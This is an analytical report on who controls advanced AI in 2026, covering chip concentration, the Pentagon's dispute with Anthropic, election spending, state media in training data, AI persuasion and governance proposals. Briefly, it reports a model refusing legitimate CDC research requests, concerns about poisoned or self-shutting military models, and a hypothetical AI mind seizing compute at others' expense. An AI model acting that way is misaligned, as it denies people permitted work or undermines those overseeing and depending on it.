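Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving. Senator Bernie Sanders joined the call for action. They were mainly concerned that humans could lose control of AI, not that a president or a company could gain too much control through it. A pause would reduce both risks while it lasted. But if Congress tried to keep the most advanced AI safe by handing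 it to a single government project, one head of government would have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

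## Who held the strongest AI in 2026, and who could overrule them

Private companies, not a government project, built the strongest AI of 2026. They depended on a handful of chip suppliers, overtook one another within weeks, and kept some of their models' abilities from most customers. That year the U.S. government tried to cut off one of these companies because it limited how the military could use its AI, and technology investors spent heavily on the congressional elections.

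### Concentration from chips to customers

Concentration is greatest at the bottom of the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that AI developers use. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales to data centres at $89 billion for the three months to late July. Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia by designing their own AI chips, but they also rely on TSMC.

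Data centres have more owners. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than the year before. In September, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Elon Musk's company xAI built it, and none of those four companies owned it. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also hold shares in them or sell competing models.

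Among developers, the lead changes hands quickly. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The best open-weight model came from Xiaomi, a Chinese company better known for phones, which reported its own score as 46.3. A newcomer from another industry could evidently get within about 12 points of the leader. That gap can't be converted into a lead in months, and the index leaves out any model that a developer keeps to itself.

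Prices have fallen much faster than the number of suppliers has grown. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, running a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Almost anyone can now afford that older capability, but the drop in price has little bearing on who controls the newest one.

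Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and it based its estimate partly on a survey of American companies. The estimate also leaves out consumers, among whom ChatGPT was far ahead. Menlo's finding that three companies took most of the money is more believable than its ranking of them.

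### Who received the strongest cyber tools

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic chose the recipients, mainly on the basis that they would use the model to secure critical software. It did not release the model to everyone because a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the government, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside use Mythos, and later gave government partners access.

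On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI had defined that level in its own safety framework, and it also judged that Astra had reached it. The version it began to release two days later refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers it picked.

Both decisions concentrated access, but neither amounts to capture, because nothing suggests that either company used its model to make an institution serve the company's interests. Safety is a good reason to limit access, but a company hoarding an advantage could give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Forethought's report on coups treats exclusive access as a danger whatever the motive. Anthropic's briefings made its access somewhat less exclusive, since officials at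 least knew what the model could do.

Some of those officials wanted to use it themselves. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos by about mid-April. Less than two months earlier, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

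In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

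Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for those that relied on it. Hegseth then barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two different laws.

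The government had a serious argument. An army that builds an AI model into its operations needs to know that the model will work, and elected officials, not company executives, are supposed to decide how the army fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, objected that a supplier's continued control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty. For example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that at a December 2025 meeting the company offered exceptions to its two limits, but only if the department phoned for permission when it needed one.

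This would have been a clumsy arrangement in a war. But it would not have given Anthropic the "veto power" over military operations that Hegseth accused it of seeking, because the department could buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

### Two courts and one set of facts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law at issue in her court defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The department had first claimed that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. When it turned out that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the department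 had installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned".

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She gave heavy weight to the timing. Hegseth announced the designation before Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying it, and the day after it became final, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin permanently blocked the measures but left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic.

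The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which in April refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

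On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make operations fail. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might interfere with a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority could therefore distinguish Lin's reasoning without rejecting it. In the majority's view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could hamper the military even if the company meant no harm and never touched the model again. Henderson would have required malicious intent under this law too, according to Steptoe's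 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws and partly because they read the same events differently. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court found that Hegseth had reacted only to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin also found no evidence in the record that the department had considered milder measures, but the appeals court was satisfied that none would have worked.

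They also disagreed about how much weight to give Claude's past refusals. In 2025 Claude had declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the appeals court counted this in the government's favour. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for government, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

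The weakest part of the majority's reasoning is that it would let the department exclude any AI developer because its model is unpredictable. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. In practice, the department would probably exclude the developers it had quarrelled with.

### What the rulings left standing

Lin's injunction still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the department may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts under the second law. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells it to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had to win only once to put anyone who uses Claude in federal work at risk.

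On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former senior national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed a brief in support. They argued that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour, and would discourage developers from setting safety limits at all (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.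 Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

The dispute contains the clearest example of a working check in 2026. A single district judge, Lin, stopped a president's order against a company he had publicly attacked. She noted that the government had complied with her preliminary order for more than five months, and this compliance is stronger evidence because the government still argued that she was wrong. Anthropic estimated that without the preliminary order it would have lost at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

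But the check protected only a company's right to speak and trade. Neither court forbade the department to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two uses that started the argument, and the department can ask another developer for help with anything the law allows. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". Whoever was right, competition among developers made it easier for the government to replace one that had said no, much as Forethought had warned.

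### An accord, a task force and an inquiry

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), its main terms are that each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

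On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton may well be able to embarrass a company that ignores the accord, but the accord gives him no legal means of making one comply. He also works for the president, so he is badly placed to restrain him.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger tools, since it can demand documents and take companies to court. An official confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Congress designed the commission to be independent of the White House, but Trump removed its two Democratic members in 2025, so companies on good terms with him might expect gentler treatment than others. An inquiry is a check on a company only if it changes what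 the company does, and the accord is still untested by a company that wants to break it.

### Suppliers who advise the buyer

A Pentagon advisory panel comes closer to giving the head of an AI company influence over an overseer. On 30 September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to recommend which technologies the armed forces should pursue. Its leaders are Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models; Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House. They work under Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic.

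Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, arguing that the panel breaks a law requiring federal advisory committees to have balanced membership, hold public meetings and open their records. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that on 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon, the panel and its contractor, the non-profit MITRE, to preserve their emails, messages and drafts. MITRE says that taking part gives a company no advantage in government purchasing.

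Two of the three leaders have companies that could gain from the panel's advice, and in November the public could not see that advice. Stigler's railroads might have obtained their truck limits through this kind of access. The access is not yet evidence of capture, which would require the panel to favour the leaders' own companies at the armed forces' expense and the Pentagon to follow its recommendations. Jackson's order matters because it preserves the record needed to find out whether this happened.

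### AI money in the midterm elections

American law lets political funds known as super PACs raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these funds fought over AI policy in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, which has money from Amodei and other supporters of AI safety, wants stricter oversight. It said it spent more than $63 million.

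Forty-one of the 48 candidates that Leading the Future supported won, or 85%, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, or 59%. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher rate doesn't show that it spent its money better. Donors may support such candidates to get a hearing from them later, which wouldn't show up in election results.

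Close contests are more informative, though each is only one case. In June Alex Bores, who had written New York State's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so the side with less money won. In November the Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, although Leading the Future's network had spent more on her than on any other candidate in the general election. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the spending on her at $4.8 million and note that Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

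Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This is hard to reconcile with the 41 winners backed by Leading the Future unless the two counts cover different races. Republicans had a bad year in any case. They lost the House, and a president's party usually loses seats in the midterms. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but this doesn't mean they chose candidates on that basis.

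There is better evidence that public opinion changed how the industry spent. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported a week before the vote that the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Miller and colleagues found that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. Donors who think their support will hurt a candidate have less to offer, although they can still give through funds with unfamiliar names, such as Building the Future, the new fund that backed Graham.

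All this spending, including Public First's, was an attempt to influence the people who oversee AI. The winning candidates Public First backed include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, in California and Colorado. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also benefit from them in the way Stigler described, because a large developer can afford compliance costs that a newcomer can't. The two networks checked each other to some extent, but both promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. Voters who wanted much less AI had no fund of comparable size.

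Nobody has yet shown that the money changed a vote in Congress. Several Democrats said after the election that they would use their new House majority against the AI companies, and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. The newly elected members take their seats in January 2027. Their votes on the first bill that both networks oppose will test their independence more than anything they said on election night.

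## What AI does to the shared record, 2023–2026

People can use a shared record to restrain the powerful only if they can find out what happened and compare accounts of it. Many people now get those accounts from a few AI systems, which could make capture either harder or easier to notice. For example, a voter who wants to know how a new member of Congress voted on AI may well ask a chatbot whose maker has a stake in the answer.

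An essay drafted with an AI model's help and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026 argues that noticing a concentration of power would not be enough to stop it. The author imagines a society of equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them greedy, that need computing power and learn from one another's different approaches. One mind gets slightly ahead and uses its lead to acquire more computing power. It crowds out the others and eventually ruins the society it also depends on. It can foresee this but carries on because the harm will fall on other minds. The others need a rule that limits whichever mind is ahead, because transparency alone would not stop it and the leader may distort what they see.

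### Whether the leader can escape the costs

The argument depends on how much of the harm the leader can pass on to others. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that cornering the computing power gives the leader 10 units of benefit now and does the society 30 units of harm later. Let s be the share of that harm the leader will bear, and d the weight it gives to later harm. The leader has reason to stop if 30 × s × d is more than 10, or s × d is more than one third. If it gives later harm full weight (d = 1), it stops when it will bear half the harm but carries on when it will bear only a fifth.

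The author assumes that every mind wants to go on existing and that the collapse eventually destroys the leader too. But such a leader would care a lot about its future and expect a heavy loss, so it should stop. The conclusion holds only if the leader can escape the collapse or doesn't care much about its distant future, and the second possibility contradicts the assumption that it wants to go on existing.

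Real companies and rulers can often escape the harm they cause. If a developer skewed its model's answers, the harm would fall on the people it misled, as long as they never found out. If they found out and could switch to another supplier, some of the harm would fall on the developer. Transparency can therefore do more than the author allows, because it sometimes makes domination harmful to those who dominate. It works best when people have many independent ways to check what they are told, and several recent studies bear on whether AI leaves them with any.

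### State media in the training data

A government can influence a model's output without controlling the company that built it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this influence for Chinese state media. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages that closely matched articles the Communist Party had scripted or distributed through an official app. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, which made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched was between 3% and 24%.

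Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the web, so the state-media text was probably in their training data.

To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, by the same researchers, warns that the documents a model learned from most recently tend to influence it more. The experiment therefore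 shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it does not measure how much such news has changed the answers of ChatGPT or Claude.

The commercial models did show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for other subjects. Across 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, models tended to favour the government more in that language where the press was less free. Good Authority reports the same pattern for the much newer GPT-5.5.

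The comparison of countries shows only a correlation. People in countries with little press freedom may also write more favourably about their government for reasons other than state media, such as fear or patriotism. The Chinese studies make a strong case that scripted text contributes, because they support each link separately. But none of them measured whether users believed the answers, and the researchers have no evidence that governments set out to influence foreign models in this way.

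China's government also directly controls domestic models. Its rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. In an example from *DeepSeek for healthcare*, the Chinese model DeepSeek was asked about the government's past failings in public health and replied that it was important to focus on "positive achievements". *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that a model's region of origin affects how it rates political figures, but could not separate the effects of training data, language and company policy.

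Developers can filter out state media. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed Russian-language text they considered likely to carry state propaganda. They believe nobody had done this before. Blocking official websites would not be enough for Chinese, because only 12% of the documents Waight and colleagues matched came from a known government or news site. The rest had been copied elsewhere. A filter also gives whoever designs it some power over the record. Outsiders could check such choices more easily with open collections like *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which contains 118 million state-media articles.

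### Whether a second model is a second opinion

Someone who distrusts one model can ask another, but this helps less if the two have learned the same things. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software then scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 being the closest. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

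These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. When they compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

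Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made answers more varied, so users can reduce the problem themselves. Jiang and colleagues describe their comparison with unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale. They also accept that methods like changing the prompt are part of the solution, so the two teams are closer on this than their papers' titles suggest.

Neither study has much bearing on politics. About 80% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared it to a river, which is harmless. Models should also give similar answers when a question has a correct one. Similar answers would be dangerous if most models repeated the same false account of how an election was lost or who started a war, and users took the agreement as confirmation.

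### Beliefs that return to their source

Models also learn from their users, who may then hear their own opinions repeated as if from an independent source. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this as a feedback loop. In the paper, "lock-in" refers to a belief becoming dominant and very hard to dislodge, not to an arrangement of power.

In the model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. Everyone makes fresh observations of their own in every round. They also tell the AI what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result back. Each person treats this as new evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if

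(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25 and the group eventually finds the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4 and the group becomes more and more certain of something false. Each person's own evidence grows steadily there, but the recycled evidence grows exponentially and outweighs it.

Whether the condition is easy to meet in a large population depends on how the AI combines beliefs. If it divides its attention equally among its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than themselves, whatever the population's size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, or abilities a model gains without learning from people, could weaken the loop.

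A simulation of the process used 100 copies of a small language model, which held opinions taken from Reddit and consulted an AI "authority" that could see all of them. On each of four topics, the copies converged on an extreme position. However, the copies received no new evidence about the world, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. That variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when each of three updated versions arrived. For the most active users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call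 this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. People may have started using the newer versions for different tasks.

### Persuasion by AI

If AI can out-argue people, whoever controls it could also try to change how people interpret the record. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

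In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence, both compared with a conversation about something else.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Listeners therefore provide little protection against false claims, and accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and deploys the system.

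But five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If one adult in ten had a single conversation like this, the lasting change in average opinion would be about 0.2 points out of 100. Repeated conversations might do more, but the experiments didn't test them. Participants were also paid for their time, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend talking to a campaign.

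Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen the companies that supply it even if everyone had equal access, because those companies decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. Persuasive AI could also help a small charity compete with a rich one.

### Finding and correcting the record

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The researchers had told the model to argue against the theories, so the result depended on their instructions as well as the model's knowledge.

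Automatic fact-checking has done less well. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not make people better on average at telling true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed that headline less.

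AI can also recover information from records that nobody had time to read. Faiz Surani and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, used a language model to search 5.2 million pages of property deeds from Santa Clara County, California. They found about 7,500 racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a home. Reading the deeds by hand would have taken an estimated 86,500 hours. The county already held the deeds, but almost nobody could have known how widespread the covenants were.

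Translation makes checking similarly easy. A person can ask a model the same political question in two languages and compare the answers, or read foreign newspapers that were once inaccessible. But few people may do this, just as few of the Beijing students with uncensored internet access read foreign news unprompted.

### Incident reports in aviation and AI

These tools help people who already suspect that something is wrong, while incident reporting can alert people who don't. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning on to other airlines. In 1976, NASA started a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots who promptly report an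 unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names before publishing what they learned.

American aviation also has mandatory reporting. AI has several reporting systems, but they are newer and mostly weaker.

| System | Who must report | Who investigates | Who can compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American aviation | Aircraft operators, after accidents and certain serious incidents | The independent National Transportation Safety Board | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground aircraft |
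| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models, after serious incidents | The developer, and the EU's AI Office if it chooses | The European Commission, which can have a model withdrawn |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models, after critical safety incidents | A state emergency office reviews reports but need not investigate | No agency, though the attorney general can seek fines for failure to report |
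| AI Incident Database | Nobody | Editors, mainly using press reports | Nobody |

Anyone can read the entries in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has been public since 2020. California, by contrast, exempts developers' reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries. Officials may learn from such reports, but their contents don't become common knowledge.

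A plane crash is also much easier to recognise than capture. California's definition of a critical incident covers events such as deaths and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model that gave slightly more favourable accounts of its owner's past would not qualify. The EU's definition comes closer to covering this bias because it includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but someone would still have to detect the bias and show that it broke such a law.

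Even in aviation, regulators don't always act on good information. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the model could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the plane on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The FAA, which had left much of the plane's safety certification to Boeing employees, followed on 13 March.

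## Proposals for keeping control of AI divided, 2021–2026

Pluralists want power to stay divided among independent centres that can contest one another. For AI, they would like something similar to aviation, where China and the European Union could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without waiting for the American regulator that had certified it. They have disagreed about what to divide, and their early proposals concerned research money, the means of defence and public decisions. By 2026, developers and legislators were trying more specific safeguards.

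### From research money to resilience

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objected to the goal of building autonomous machines that outperform people at most things, arguing that the goal itself centralises power. A developer can best claim that its machine is autonomous if it puts more resources into the machine and involves fewer people, so a small group of engineers ends up directing a great deal of money. The paper's most extreme example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. That is nearly $7 million per employee, roughly equal to Soviet investment per employee of the state planning agency in 1975. The comparison is only suggestive, because the planners decided what a whole country would build.

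Siddarth and colleagues wanted to divide research money among many approaches that help people work together, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as models. Funders and researchers would have to choose these approaches themselves. They also called the pursuit of general AI unproductive and said the promised systems had failed to appear. ChatGPT came out eleven months after the paper, and investors have since had less reason to fund other approaches. The paper's argument about centralisation has held up better than its argument about usefulness.

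In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, secure software and tools for checking claims. Individuals and small communities could then protect themselves better and would rely less on a powerful protector. He gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay independent. But many technologies, including models that find security flaws, help both attackers and defenders.

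In January 2025 Buterin added a proposal for an emergency shutdown, in which large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed a new digital permit every week. The same permit would work on every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running. Someone who took control of one body could not use it to gain an advantage over others, but could threaten to shut down everyone's chips.

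Glen Weyl, who had co-written *How AI Fails Us*, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, focused on public decisions in *Plurality* (2024). They want to divide influence over agendas and public money among groups that disagree. One of their tools is Polis, which Taiwan used in 2015 to consult people about Uber. Participants vote on one another's short statements. Software then groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that are popular across the groups. This makes it harder for the largest group to dominate, although a government can ignore the result.

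Another tool is quadratic funding, which uses a public or charitable fund to top up private donations. If people give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

A hundred people who give $1 each therefore get $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 gets only $100. But if that one donor splits the $100 among a hundred false accounts, the project also gets $10,000. So the scheme needs a reliable register of real people, and whoever keeps the register could take control of it.

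Danielle Allen, a political philosopher who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, calls her approach power-sharing liberalism. She regards a real say in government as a basic right that a state may not trade away for prosperity. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024), Allen and colleagues argue that citizens should share authority over AI as political equals. They propose more technical staff for democratic institutions and public investment in goods that markets neglect. On this view, the contented voters in Hadshar's scenario, who grow richer while a small group makes the big decisions, have lost a basic right, and their greater wealth does not make up for it. However, anyone trying to capture the government would target these democratic institutions first.

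Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, went further towards open access in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued against restricting powerful models to a few developers, because such limits are hard to enforce once training becomes cheaper and make a society's safety depend on those developers never making a mistake. They preferred resilience, which divides responsibility for defence among the many organisations that AI might be used to attack. Email providers, for example, filter out fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Their case assumes that AI will take decades to transform the economy, which would give these defences time to adapt. If AI improves as fast as Cotra considers possible, there may not be enough time.

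### Sharing models, chips and contracts

Forethought recommends that developers share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups. This would spread the best AI beyond a few hands and give a parliament or a court expert advice as good as the president's. However, more people could then misuse or leak the model. The developer would also decide which groups count as independent, and might leave out its critics. A legal right of access would prevent that, but a government would then decide which groups qualify.

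Open weights divide control further because the developer can't withdraw them. That is also their main drawback, since anyone can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards.

A dominant company can also use an open release against its rivals. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to his board in October 2022. Altman wanted to beat Stability AI to releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on home computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. OpenAI published no such model until 2025, so the email is evidence of Altman's motive but doesn't show whether the strategy would have worked.

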